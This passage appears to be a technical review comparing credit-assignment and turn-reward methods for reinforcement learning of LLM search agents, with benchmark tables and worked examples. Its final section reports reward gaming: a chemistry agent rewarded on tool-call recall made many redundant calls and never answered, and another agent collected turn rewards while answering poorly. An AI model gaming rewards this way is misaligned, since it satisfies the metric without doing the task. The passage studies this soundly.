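*State2State* (2026), which uses GiGPO as one of its training algorithms, gives the final combination as

advantage = rollout's GRPO advantage + ω × step advantage

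where ω sets the weight of the local comparison. In this invented example, four agents have to heat an apple. Three of them reach an open fridge with the apple inside, and the fourth fails without finding it. The reward for success is 1, γ is 0.95 and ω is 1.

| Rollout | Action at the fridge | What followed | Step return | Step advantage | GRPO advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the apple | Success 2 steps later | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1 | 2.07 |
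| B | Closes the fridge | Success 10 steps later | 0.60 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.26 |
| C | Closes the fridge | Failure | 0 | −1.33 | −1 | −2.33 |

GRPO gives A and B the same credit, while GiGPO gives A more because it succeeded sooner. If all the rollouts succeed, GRPO's advantage is zero, but GiGPO's step comparison still gives the quicker ones more credit. If they all fail, every return is zero and the model learns nothing from either signal.

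This method suits games such as ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both give the agent a list of permitted actions at each step, so different rollouts often arrive at the same text. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GiGPO completed 90.8 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 72.8 per cent of WebShop tasks, while GRPO completed 77.6 and 66.1 per cent. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes these figures from the original GiGPO paper.

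Exact repeats are rarer in open search. Every rollout starts from the same question, so the first queries always form a comparable group. After that, two agents match only if their searches returned identical text. This can happen when each search returns three passages from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but it is less likely on the open web, where an agent can word its query in many ways and choose from a huge number of pages. A match can also mislead, because two agents reading the same passage may have learned different things in earlier turns. HGPO, a later variant, therefore also compares the agents' recent histories.

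The results on long search tasks are mixed. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) trained agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard multi-step questions with a fixed document collection. With a 32-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 38.2 per cent and GRPO 33.3, but with an 8-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 26.1 and GRPO 27.7. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and other tools, a small Gemma model scored 13.3 per cent after GiGPO training, 34.3 after GRPO and 23.4 with no training. The GiGPO agents also took the fewest turns on BrowseComp-Plus, averaging 6.7 with the 8-billion-parameter model against 10.8 for GRPO. GiGPO's preference for quick success may have taught them to stop too early.

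### Grounded Credit Assignment

Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA), from Liu and colleagues, doesn't need repeated states, because it divides credit by what each part of a rollout does. It splits the text that the model wrote into three segments:

- evidence-finding searches, meaning all valid searches up to and including the first retrieval hit;
- other searches, meaning those after the first hit, all searches in a rollout without a hit, and malformed calls;
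- the answer turn.

The program then adjusts the advantage of each token slightly:

token advantage = A + 0.2 × |A| × coefficient × salience

A is the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage. Salience is a number from 0 to 0.5 that sets how strongly the correction applies to each token. The coefficient depends on the segment and the rollout's outcome.

| Rollout | Evidence-finding searches | Other searches | Answer |
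|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, right answer | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1 |
| Hit, wrong answer | +0.5 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Hit, ran out of turns | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| No hit, wrong answer | none | 0 | 0 |
| No hit, right answer, evidence available | none | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| No hit, right answer, no evidence available | none | no update | no update |

To fill in the last two rows, the program sends the search engine its own queries, built from the gold answer. If these queries find nothing and no other rollout in the group had a hit, the agent could only have answered from memory, so the trainer excludes its rollout from the update. The rollout still counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation.

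If the fragrance rollout that found Britney Spears's biography and answered "Houston" has a GRPO advantage of −1, then at maximum salience GCA gives its two searches −0.95 and its wrong answer −1.1. In a correct rollout with an advantage of 1, the first two searches get 1.05, the extra search for McComb gets 0.99 and the answer gets 1.1. GCA therefore still penalises a good search in a failed rollout, but by 5 per cent less than GRPO does.

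Salience concentrates the correction on particular tokens. It gives more weight to tokens the model was unsure about when the coefficient is positive, such as a well-chosen word in a query, and to tokens the model chose confidently when the coefficient is negative, such as a digit in a wrong year. The program computes salience from the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives.

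The first-hit rule is crude, and the paper's worked example departs from it. In the rollout about the castle in Jane Siberry's birthplace, the gold answer, Casa Loma, appeared only near the end, so under the rule the earlier searches should count as evidence-finding. The paper's annotations instead mark the search that identified Siberry as a hit and the next two as redundant.

#### Why the correction never flips a sign

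The largest coefficient is 1 and the largest salience is 0.5, so the correction can't exceed 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of the advantage. Because |A| equals A times its sign, A factors out of the formula:

token advantage = A × (1 + ε), where ε = 0.2 × sign of A × coefficient × salience

Since ε lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the bracket lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and every token keeps the sign of A. Clipping depends only on that sign and on the ratio of the token's probabilities, so GCA doesn't change which tokens the trainer clips. The GRPO update is the ordinary one with each token's contribution multiplied by its bracket.

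Under the same formula, a zero-variance group still gives no signal, because A is zero and so is any multiple of it. At the end of training, 70 per cent of groups had zero variance under GCA, compared with 75 per cent under Search-R1.

Liu and colleagues argue that such a small correction can matter because it always pushes evidence-finding searches in the same direction. In the earlier group of eight where searching made no difference to accuracy, GRPO's advantages for the four rollouts with a hit (1, 1, −1 and −1) sum to zero. The largest possible correction changes the advantages of their evidence-finding searches to 1.05, 1.05, −0.95 and −0.95. These sum to 0.2, which gives the model a slight net incentive to search.

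#### Accuracy and evidence

Liu and colleagues trained GCA and Search-R1 on the same questions with the same search tool. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent, and those for GCA are averages over three training runs.

| Test set | Search-R1, 3B | GiGPO, 3B | GCA, 3B | Search-R1, 30B | GCA, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 47.2 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| TriviaQA | 62.7 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
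| PopQA | 40.3 | 42.4 | 42.9 | 46.7 | 50.1 |
| HotpotQA | 36.4 | 36.9 | 44.7 | 45.7 | 52.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.9 | 37.0 | 44.1 | 46.1 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue | 12.1 | 12.6 | 18.7 | 19.6 | 27.8 |
| Bamboogle | 28.0 | 64.1 | 39.2 | 47.2 | 56.8 |
| Average | 37.4 | 42.1 | 43.1 | 46.3 | 52.6 |

GCA beat Search-R1 on every dataset, with the largest gains on multi-hop questions. The GCA runs also used a five times stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Search-R1 trained with the stronger penalty averaged 36.6, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gain.

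GiGPO beat GCA by 25 points on Bamboogle, and that one small set accounts for its high average. Over the other six sets, GiGPO averages 38.4, slightly below Search-R1's 38.9 and well below GCA's 43.7. The Bamboogle score probably comes more from GiGPO's experimental set-up than from how it divides credit. GiGPO's scores match those Tan and colleagues quote from the original paper, so Liu and colleagues probably didn't rerun it. Tan and colleagues' own method, trained in GiGPO's set-up, scored 64.5 on Bamboogle.

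For the small model, the share of correct answers supported by evidence rose from 76.9 to 93.4 per cent. It rose from 42.9 to 96.0 per cent on Bamboogle and from 71.8 to 98.4 on MuSiQue, reversing the decline under Search-R1. The small model improved by finding evidence more often, in 64.7 per cent of rollouts instead of 45.8. Once it had found evidence, it answered correctly 66 per cent of the time under either method. The larger model improved both at finding evidence and at answering correctly once it had found it. Its supported share rose only from 92.3 to 94.1 per cent because it had started high.

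#### Ablations and the size of the correction

The table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues removed parts of GCA from the small model, again averaging three runs.

| Version | Exact match | Rollouts with a hit | Correct answers with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.4 | 45.8 | 76.9 |
| GCA, same salience for every token in a segment | 42.0 | 57.9 | 87.6 |
| GCA, all searches in one segment | 40.3 | 53.8 | 82.0 |
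| Full GCA | 43.1 | 64.7 | 93.4 |

Splitting the searches at the first hit contributed most. The exact coefficients seem less important. Average exact match was 42.9 when a separate procedure learned the sizes of the coefficients and kept only their signs fixed.

Larger corrections reduced or eliminated the gain. Raising the factor from 0.2 to 0.5, which lifts the cap to 25 per cent, lowered the small model's average to 40.8, and a factor of 1 lowered it to 37.9, close to Search-R1. Multiplying all the coefficients by 1.5 gave 36.9, slightly worse than Search-R1. For the larger model, multiplying them by 1.25 cut the gain from 6.3 points to half a point. In a diagnostic run where the correction could be as large as the advantage, the model's choice of words became steadily more random, and training collapsed after about 145 steps.

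These tests are too noisy to locate the best size. Halving every coefficient is the same under the formula as halving the factor of 0.2, yet the two runs scored 41.2 and 43.7. The main result is more reliable, since the three full GCA runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

#### How far it differs from a turn reward

Like every outcome-trained search agent, GCA uses the gold answer to score the final answer, but it also uses it to test each search result for a hit. It therefore needs the same information as TSPO and has the same trouble with yes-or-no questions. Leaving those questions out of training raised accuracy on NQ and HotpotQA by about 0.7 points in a single short run. For tasks with no gold answer, Liu and colleagues suggest automated tests or a judge that checks whether the evidence supports the answer, but they haven't tried either.

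The hit has more influence in TSPO, which can teach the model to search even when every answer in a group is wrong. GCA can only strengthen or weaken credit that comes from differences in the final answers.

### Hindsight credit

The remaining methods need only the final result. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, shows the model the successful end of a task and measures how probable each of its earlier actions looks with that knowledge. It divides this figure by the average for all actions in the rollout, limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and computes

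hindsight value = ratio × γ^(steps left) × final reward

The trainer normalises these values within the group and adds them to GRPO's advantage. In successful rollouts, it discards negative hindsight signals so that no action gets less credit than GRPO would give it. In a failed rollout the final reward is zero, so the ratio has no effect.

The theory behind this method compares an action's probability when the outcome is known with its probability when it isn't. HCAPO replaces the second probability with an average over the rollout's other actions, so an action that was obvious from the start will score well even if knowing the outcome made it no more likely.

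The seven-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO completed 91.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8 per cent of WebShop tasks, about one point or less above GiGPO's results on each. Averaging each step's value with the next step's raised the ALFWorld completion rate to 96.9 per cent. Scoring the actions took 8.3 per cent of training time.

It isn't clear how much of the gain over GRPO comes from hindsight. With the discount factor γ at 0.95, an action ten steps from the end gets 0.6 times the value of the last one, a bigger difference than the ratio can make. The ablation changes only the weight of the whole added term, so it doesn't separate the effect of hindsight from that of discounting. Raising that weight from 0 to 1 increased the smallest model's ALFWorld success rate from 72.8 to 87.0 per cent.

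On the seven search datasets, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3 for the seven-billion-parameter model, against 47.2 for GiGPO. But the model's seven individual scores average 47.3, so the two methods perform about equally.

### Adjusting the mixture of credit

GiGPO gives its step comparison the same weight everywhere. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which varies the weight from step to step:

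advantage = (1 − λ) × rollout advantage + λ × step advantage

λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × surprise, up to a maximum of 1

Surprise is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the agent's response, divided by the average for the whole rollout. A typical response therefore gets a λ of 0.75. The researchers reason that an unsure model is more likely to be choosing between actions with different consequences, so a local comparison is more useful there. To check this, they sampled 32 new responses at each of 64 steps from a trained agent. Two responses led to different actions 17.9 per cent of the time at the more surprising step of each pair, and 10.4 per cent of the time at the other step.

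In ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.9 per cent. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1, while the rollout advantage alone reached 85.9 and the step advantage alone 84.6. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each rollout lowered GACA's result to 88.5, which suggests that it matters which steps get the larger weights.

Each model had only one training run, and the reported score comes from the checkpoint that did best in evaluation, after 275 updates. GACA scored 92.2 after 150 updates, which is as long as Tan and colleagues trained their agents. The original GiGPO score was 86.7, but a later GiGPO run in a newer version of the training software reached 93.3, so the controls within the paper are better evidence than its comparisons with published scores. The experiments cover only ALFWorld and WebShop. In open search, GACA would have the same difficulty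 as GiGPO in finding repeated states.

### Self-Credit

Yin and colleagues' method uses the agent's own citations to assign credit. When the rollout grows too long for the model's context, the agent writes a summary to replace the earlier text and cites the turns that held critical evidence. It also lists citations at the end. The trainer multiplies the advantage of each cited turn by a weight and leaves the other turns' advantages unchanged.

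An agent could cite everything, so the program checks its citations against other rollouts for the same question. Two searches match if the documents they returned overlap substantially, a looser test than GiGPO's. The rules are:

- in a successful rollout, a cited turn gets extra credit, and more if at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a match;
- it loses the extra credit if a failed rollout also cites a match;
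- in a failed rollout, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite a match.

The weights are all positive, so, as in GCA, no advantage changes sign and a zero-variance group gives no signal. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3 | 27.7 |
| Summaries with equal credit for all turns | 36.9 | 32.1 |
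| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit, no comparison between rollouts | 41.0 | 28.9 |
| Self-Credit, no extra penalty for repeated failures | 34.9 | 26.5 |
| Self-Credit, all turns treated as cited | 42.2 | 27.7 |
| Self-Credit, random citations | 38.6 | 32.5 |

The second row is the fairest baseline, because summaries alone let an agent search for longer. Self-Credit scored 10.1 points higher than this baseline with the larger model and 8.5 points higher with the smaller one. The main scores are averages over three training runs, but the test set has only 83 questions, so each question counts for 1.2 points and the smaller differences between ablations mean little.

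The penalty for repeated failures made the largest difference. Without it, the smaller model learned to search too much and often did not commit to an answer. On GAIA, the small Gemma model scored 39.2 per cent with Self-Credit, 4.9 points above GRPO.

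## Whether turn rewards speed up learning and raise accuracy

Supporters of turn rewards claim that agents trained with them improve sooner, collapse less often during training and end up more accurate. A sceptic can accept the first two claims and still reject the third. If turn rewards only speed up learning, an agent rewarded for the final answer alone will eventually become as accurate, and the choice between the two methods will depend on the resources each requires.

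The evidence for the three claims differs in kind, and so does the number of training runs behind it.

| Work | Speed | Stability | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Reward curves, five runs | Same curves | One score per method |
| Wang and colleagues (IGPO) | F1 curves on seven test sets | Same curves | One score per version |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues (StepSearch) | F1 curves | Same curves | One score per setting |
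| *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* | None | Collapsed runs out of ten | One score per version |
| Liu and colleagues (GCA) | None | Traces from training | Three runs for GCA, one score for its baseline |

### Faster early learning

Wei and colleagues trained each agent five times, so their curves are the best evidence on speed. The agent that got a reward after every turn learned faster over the first 100 of 500 steps. Some of this early lead probably came from learning the format, since its turn reward includes a term for format and its format score stayed high throughout. The agents trained with the terminal and merged rewards struggled with the format, particularly on HotpotQA, where mistakes kept the program from evaluating their answers. The curves also don't isolate the effect of reward placement, because the merged and per-turn agents had different extra rewards.

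In StepSearch, the search-key reward sped up early learning the most, even though it is given at the end of the rollout, so a reward doesn't have to be given at each turn to speed up learning. When used alone, however, the search-key reward sometimes made training collapse.

IGPO's curves rose above those of its two ablated versions on all seven test sets. When Wang and colleagues plotted performance against the number of tokens used in updates, the gap between IGPO and GRPO widened as training went on. This is evidence against the idea that outcome-only training just needs more time to catch up, at least over the length of training they tried. They also report that the IGPO agents' searches reduced the model's uncertainty about the gold answer more than the GRPO agents' searches did. IGPO rewards agents for nearly the same thing, so this result confirms that the training worked as designed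 but is only weak evidence about accuracy.

Training in fewer steps doesn't always take less computation. IGPO's reward takes almost no computation, but the judge that Wei and colleagues use has about 120 billion parameters and reads every rollout. Curves plotted against training steps don't include that computation.

### Stability

*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* compared the stability of its multi-agent system, M-ASK, with that of Search-R1 by training each ten times and counting the runs whose performance fell to nearly zero and never recovered. One Search-R1 run had collapsed by step 200, seven by step 500 and nine by step 1,000. None of the M-ASK runs collapsed.

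The difference is too large to be due to chance, but turn rewards may not explain it. M-ASK gives one model separate instructions for five roles, which are planning, searching, summarising the results, updating a set of notes and answering. Its outputs stayed short, while Search-R1's soon grew past 1,000 tokens. The researchers credit the combination of short outputs, filtered search results and denser reward. The count compares only the two complete systems, so it can't separate these causes. Ten runs of M-ASK with only the final reward would have isolated the effect of the turn rewards.

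In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the agents trained with terminal and merged rewards varied a good deal between runs and sometimes got worse late in training, while the per-turn agent kept improving. PPO baselines often collapsed, and in those cases the final comparison uses the last stable checkpoint, so it leaves out most of the damage from instability. The comparison also suggests a simple alternative to turn rewards, since saving checkpoints and stopping in time loses only about 1.5 points of exact match.

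Outcome-only training can be stable. Jin and colleagues found PPO stable with the same seven-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues omit GRPO's curves for the search task because they say it "consistently crashes during training", but Wang and colleagues trained it to an average F1 of 51.9, slightly above the 51.5 of their PPO run. Liu and colleagues ran outcome-only GRPO past 900 steps and ended with a usable agent.

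The learning rate is the most likely reason for the difference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that GRPO tends to collapse at higher learning rates. The successful runs of Wang and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues both used a rate of one millionth, and Jin and colleagues used a higher rate in the GRPO runs that collapsed than in their later ones. Having more rollouts per question is a less likely reason. IGPO's GRPO baseline used 16 and Search-R1 used five, but Jin and colleagues found that adding rollouts made the collapse worse.

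Extra signals can also make training unstable. Training collapsed when Liu and colleagues let their credit corrections grow as large as the advantage. The evidence supports using turn rewards to stabilize a fragile training set-up, though a lower learning rate may also work.

### StepSearch in three papers

Final accuracy is harder to judge because a method's ranking depends heavily on who tested it. StepSearch is the clearest example. The table gives the unweighted average of exact match scores on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Every agent searched the 2018 Wikipedia.

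| Agent | Tested by | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, final answer only | Wang, Zheng and colleagues | 0.179 | 0.322 |
| GRPO, final answer only | Wang, Zheng and colleagues | 0.213 | 0.305 |
| Search-R1, base model | Wang, Zheng and colleagues | 0.194 | 0.355 |
| Search-R1, retrained | Liu and colleagues | 0.278 | not tested |
| Search-R1, released model | Wei and colleagues | not tested | 0.362 |
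| StepSearch, base model | Wang, Zheng and colleagues | 0.294 | 0.362 |
| StepSearch, released model | Wei and colleagues | not tested | 0.325 |

The seven-billion-parameter StepSearch model scores 4.0 points higher than its own team's PPO baseline, but only 0.7 points higher than the Search-R1 model that the team tested. In Wei and colleagues' tests, StepSearch scores 3.7 points lower than Search-R1.

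The small model shows the same pattern. StepSearch scored 11.5 points above its team's PPO run but only 1.6 points above Liu and colleagues' outcome-trained agent. That comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues' agent started from the instruction-tuned version of the model, trained on different questions and had a format term in its reward. But the outcome-only scores in this column span ten points, nearly as much as StepSearch's reported gain over PPO.

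Wei and colleagues report scores of 0.373 for StepSearch and 0.432 for outcome-only PPO across all seven test sets. About two-thirds of the gap comes from the three single-hop sets. Unlike Search-R1, StepSearch had not trained on any single-hop questions.

Format errors may account for some of the rest. Wei and colleagues found that only 55.5 per cent of StepSearch's outputs followed the format, against 89.5 per cent of Search-R1's. But they checked against Search-R1's format rules, and StepSearch was trained with a different prompt, so some of the errors may be differences of convention. A model can also answer correctly despite a format error. The untrained base model followed the format 10.1 per cent of the time but gave an exact match on 17.4 per cent of the questions.

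In the IGPO results table, StepSearch, which uses turn rewards, averages 46.0, while the outcome-only agents Search-R1 and DeepResearcher average 49.2 and 53.9. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier turn-reward methods lag behind the best outcome-only methods. However, they copied these numbers from other publications, and StepSearch's average covers only four multi-hop test sets, while the other two also include three easier sets. On the four multi-hop sets alone, Search-R1 averages 45.9 and DeepResearcher 52.7. StepSearch is therefore level with Search-R1 and well behind DeepResearcher, which searched the live web rather than a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

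The 46.0 and the 37.3 from Wei and colleagues are scores on different metrics and different test sets. The 46.0 is an F1 score, and the same StepSearch model scores 36.2 on exact match.

Training data also had a visible effect. StepSearch scored an F1 of 32.4 on MuSiQue, the only set it had trained on, which almost equals IGPO's 32.7 even though IGPO could use Google.

### Baselines and noise

Reported scores vary even for Search-R1, the usual baseline. With the 7B instruction-tuned model, its average F1 over the four multi-hop datasets is 35.6 in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, 40.2 in the table from Wang and colleagues, and 41.0 in the StepSearch paper. This 5.4-point spread is larger than many of the gains researchers attribute to turn rewards.

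Comparisons are more reliable when one team trains both agents, but a weak baseline can still exaggerate the gain. IGPO's 16.6-point gain with the three-billion-parameter model, for example, is over a GRPO baseline with an F1 of only 32.3. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with the same algorithm, also without turn rewards, and it averaged 37.4 on exact match. F1 can't be lower than exact match on the same answers, so the IGPO baseline's F1 was at least 5.1 points lower. The two teams used different search engines and training questions, and nobody knows how much of the gain would remain over a better baseline.

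IGPO's result with a 7-billion-parameter model is more convincing because IGPO beat both its team's GRPO run and the independently trained DeepResearcher by at least six points.

Small gains are the most likely to be due to chance. Across three GCA runs by Liu and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.56 points with the small model and 0.29 with the large one. If other agents vary as much as the small one did, the gap between two single runs has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.6 points. Wei and colleagues report a lead of 1.5 points over outcome-only PPO, which is just inside that margin. Liang and colleagues found a gain of 2.7 points with three seeds per agent, which is less likely to be due to chance.

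The same table from Wei and colleagues is also a reason not to treat turn rewards as one method. Its three PPO agents with a reward at each turn are StepSearch at 0.373, PPR at 0.393, and the team's own agent at 0.447. PPR uses a trainable model to score the turns. StepSearch and PPR both score below outcome-only PPO, although the PPR score is copied from the PPR paper.

Their Sokoban result has a different weakness. Rewarding the agent at each turn instead of at the end raised the share of solved puzzles by 14.8 percentage points. But each puzzle had only one box, so the reward for pushing it onto a target arrived together with the much larger reward for solving the puzzle. The only earlier rewards were 0.5 for correct format and −0.1 for each step with the puzzle unfinished. The experiment shows that immediate feedback on format and delay can help PPO, but it doesn't test whether an agent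 learns faster from credit for good intermediate moves.

### Whether gains grow with the number of turns

If the signal from a single final reward weakens over many turns, turn rewards should help more on questions that need more searches. The table gives the gain from turn rewards in percentage points, averaged over the three single-hop and the four multi-hop test sets in each paper.

| Comparison | Model size | Metric | Single-hop gain | Multi-hop gain |
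|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn reward over terminal reward (Wei and colleagues) | 7B | Exact match | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| IGPO over GRPO (Wang and colleagues) | 3B | F1 | 12.9 | 19.4 |
| IGPO over GRPO (Wang and colleagues) | 7B | F1 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| GCA over Search-R1 (Liu and colleagues) | 3B | Exact match | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| GCA over Search-R1 (Liu and colleagues) | 30B | Exact match | 3.8 | 8.2 |
| M-ASK with turn rewards over M-ASK without (*Beyond Monolithic Architectures*) | 7B | F1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |

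The multi-hop gain is larger in all six rows. Multi-hop scores start lower and have more room to rise, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The multi-hop gain is also larger as a share of the baseline's errors in every row.

M-ASK has the widest gap between multi-hop and single-hop questions, but it probably overstates the effect of turn rewards on an ordinary agent. Without turn rewards, M-ASK scored 28.5 on the multi-hop sets. In the same experiments, Search-R1, a single agent trained on the final answer, scored 35.6, and an untrained model given passages from one search scored 26.2. Five roles that share one final score seem to learn little on multi-hop questions, so some of the 15.2 points gained from turn rewards come from fixing a problem created by the division into roles. The complete M-ASK system scored 8.1 points higher than Search-R1 on multi-hop questions and 3.7 points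 higher on single-hop ones.

Removing turn rewards was the only change that hurt M-ASK much more on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones. When the researchers removed the roles that summarise results and keep notes, M-ASK lost 2.6 points on single-hop sets and 2.9 on multi-hop sets, so the rest of the architecture doesn't explain why the multi-hop gain is larger.

Some other results fit the prediction less well. MuSiQue should benefit most because its questions need up to four hops, compared with two in HotpotQA. But in four of the five comparisons from Wei, Wang, Liu and their colleagues, it gained the fewest points of the four multi-hop sets. Its low starting score makes this harder to interpret. GCA raised the small model's MuSiQue score by 6.7 points from 12.1, which was the smallest gain in points but the largest in proportion.

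The number of turns also varies little across these search experiments, with limits of two to ten. The largest exact-match lead, 16.6 points over a merged reward, comes from the shortest test, two-turn TriviaQA. That test compared GRPO variants whose training was unstable, so the lead may be due more to the algorithm than to episode length.

Work on software covers longer tasks. Cui and colleagues gained 4.4 points from test and file scores when the agent could take 200 turns, and 5.1 and 3.4 points on two benchmarks with a limit of 500. These gains are no larger than GCA's with five turns. The benchmarks differ too much for a close comparison, but the results don't suggest that the benefit keeps growing as tasks get longer.

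### Whether gains shrink as models grow

A stronger model solves more questions by itself, so it should need extra rewards less. The table compares gains, again in points, within papers that tested two model sizes. The StepSearch row covers only the four multi-hop sets, and the last row comes from a different benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus.

| Method and baseline | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
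| StepSearch over its team's PPO | 11.5 (3B) | 4.0 (7B) |
| IGPO over GRPO | 16.6 (3B) | 8.3 (7B) |
| SLATE over Search-R1 | 9.3 (3B) | 3.0 (7B) |
| PPO with a format reward over PPO without | 8.6 (3B) | 0.3 (7B) |
| GCA over Search-R1 | 5.7 (3B) | 6.3 (30B) |
| Self-Credit over summaries alone | 8.5 (8B) | 10.1 (32B) |

StepSearch, IGPO and SLATE each gain at most half as much at seven billion parameters as at three billion. The format reward that Jin and colleagues added to the final score shows the same pattern, although it isn't a turn reward. This suggests that small models benefit from almost any help with behaviour they haven't yet mastered, and that the gains shrink as much because the baselines at three billion parameters are weak as because of anything specific to turn rewards.

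The gains from GCA and Self-Credit don't shrink with a stronger model. Unlike the methods above them, these two add no reward and only divide the outcome credit differently. A possible reason is that extra rewards help most when every attempt at a question fails, which happens less often with a stronger model. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for IGPO's larger gain with the small model. Misplaced credit arises in groups where some attempts succeed and others fail, and a stronger model still produces many such groups. This explanation isn't established, because it rests on only three methods whose gains shrink and two whose gains don't, and StepSearch uses PPO, which doesn't group attempts.

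The two models in the GCA comparison also differ in more than size. Liu and colleagues trained the small model with GRPO and the large one with GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole rollouts instead of single tokens. The large model is a mixture of experts, so only some of its parameters are active for any one token. It averaged 35.8 before training, compared with 14.0 for the small one. Its gain was also sensitive to the size of the credit corrections.

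Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested no model above seven billion parameters, and they warn that models of 14 or 32 billion may suffer more from reward collapse and unstable training. If so, turn rewards could still help with stability at sizes where they no longer improve accuracy, or they could themselves cause these problems. Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained a 304-billion-parameter model but report no outcome-only run for it, so their results can't settle the question.

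### An experiment that would decide the matter

One team would have to train every agent, with one algorithm, the same questions and a fixed copy of the documents. It would compare four rewards:

- the final answer plus a format reward;
- the same, with turn rewards added to the final score;
- the same, with each turn reward given at the turn that earned it;
- the same, with the turn rewards shuffled among the turns of each rollout.

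All four versions should include the format reward because it accounts for much of the gain in small models. The shuffled version keeps the same number and sizes of rewards but removes the information about which turns were useful. The learning rate would need to be tuned separately for each version, with equal computation, or the comparison might only show which reward is least affected by a poor learning rate.

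Training three sizes of one model family, such as 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, would test whether the gain shrinks as models get larger. Sorting test questions by the number of searches they need, and adding a task of 50 turns or more, would test whether the gain grows with task length. If scores vary as much as Liu and colleagues measured for the small model, five runs per version would give a margin of error of about 0.7 points on a difference, small enough to detect a gain of 1.5 points. The experiment would need 60 training runs for each set of training tasks, before any tuning. The team would record accuracy after fixed numbers of rollouts, the share of runs that collapse and the computation spent on judging turns. It would also report the score at the final step, because choosing the last stable checkpoint hides instability.

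If the agent rewarded turn by turn stayed ahead after the outcome-only agent had stopped improving, and its lead held at 30 billion parameters, the claim that turn rewards raise accuracy would be sound. If the outcome-only agent caught up, turn rewards would only save rollouts, and they would be worth using when they take fewer resources than the rollouts they save. If the agent with shuffled rewards did equally well, the benefit would come from steadier training, and scoring each search carefully would be unnecessary.

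## Whether turn rewards invite gaming

Sceptics also predict that turn rewards will lead to gaming, in which an agent learns to collect the extra reward without getting better at the task. Two earlier results fit this prediction. StepSearch's search-key reward sometimes made training collapse when it was the only addition, and the agent that Wei and colleagues trained on each turn separately earned high turn rewards but answered few questions correctly. Researchers who have studied gaming directly found it under outcome rewards too.

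### A chemistry agent that called everything

The clearest case is *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained an agent to answer chemistry questions with tools, such as one that looks up a compound's molecular weight. Each question comes with a list of the correct calls, 3.15 on average. The reward is one score for the whole rollout, so it isn't strictly a turn reward, but it raises the same problem because it scores the calls and ignores the answer.

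In one version, the reward was recall, the share of the listed calls that the agent made with the right arguments. Extra calls cost nothing. After 100 training steps, a Qwen2.5-7B agent made 18.3 calls per question, and half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It called 98 per cent of the right tools, but only 20 per cent of its calls were to a right tool. In 97 per cent of episodes it used up its budget of 16 calls without giving an answer. (The average is higher than the budget. The precision and recall figures imply about 16 calls per question, so the 18.3 may include malformed ones.)

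Dariani and colleagues fixed this by adding precision, the share of the agent's calls that are on the list. F1 combines precision and recall. The table shows both rewards for an invented question with three listed calls. The program scales each reward to run from −1 to 1.

| Agent's calls | Recall | Precision | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
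| All three and 15 others | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | −0.43 |

The researchers tried three versions of the F1 reward. All three agents averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls, rarely repeated a call and always gave an answer, although two of the rewards still did not depend on the answer's content. Once an agent has made the right calls, any further call lowers its F1, so it has a reason to stop by writing an answer, which ends the episode.

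The experiment was set up to expose the flaw. The best system in the study starts by imitating correct rollouts, but the experiment left out this warm-up so that only the reward would shape the agent's behaviour. The recall reward also lacked the outcome component that most systems with turn rewards keep. The result therefore shows how badly a reward for calls can go wrong if nothing limits it, but gives little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

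Better tool calls didn't always lead to better answers, even with the F1 reward. When the researchers applied it after the warm-up, the F1 for choosing tools rose on all three models they trained. The share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct rose by three percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 69.5 to 64.0 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The test had 200 questions, so that drop is 11 answers and could be chance.

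Adding a check that the answer used the exact values the tools had returned did not help either. Only 57 per cent of the numbers in the agent's answers matched exactly, though 92 per cent were within 1 per cent of the right value. The agent trained with this check was the least stable of the three, so an outcome reward can do harm if it marks good answers wrong.

### Rewarding tool use only when the answer is right

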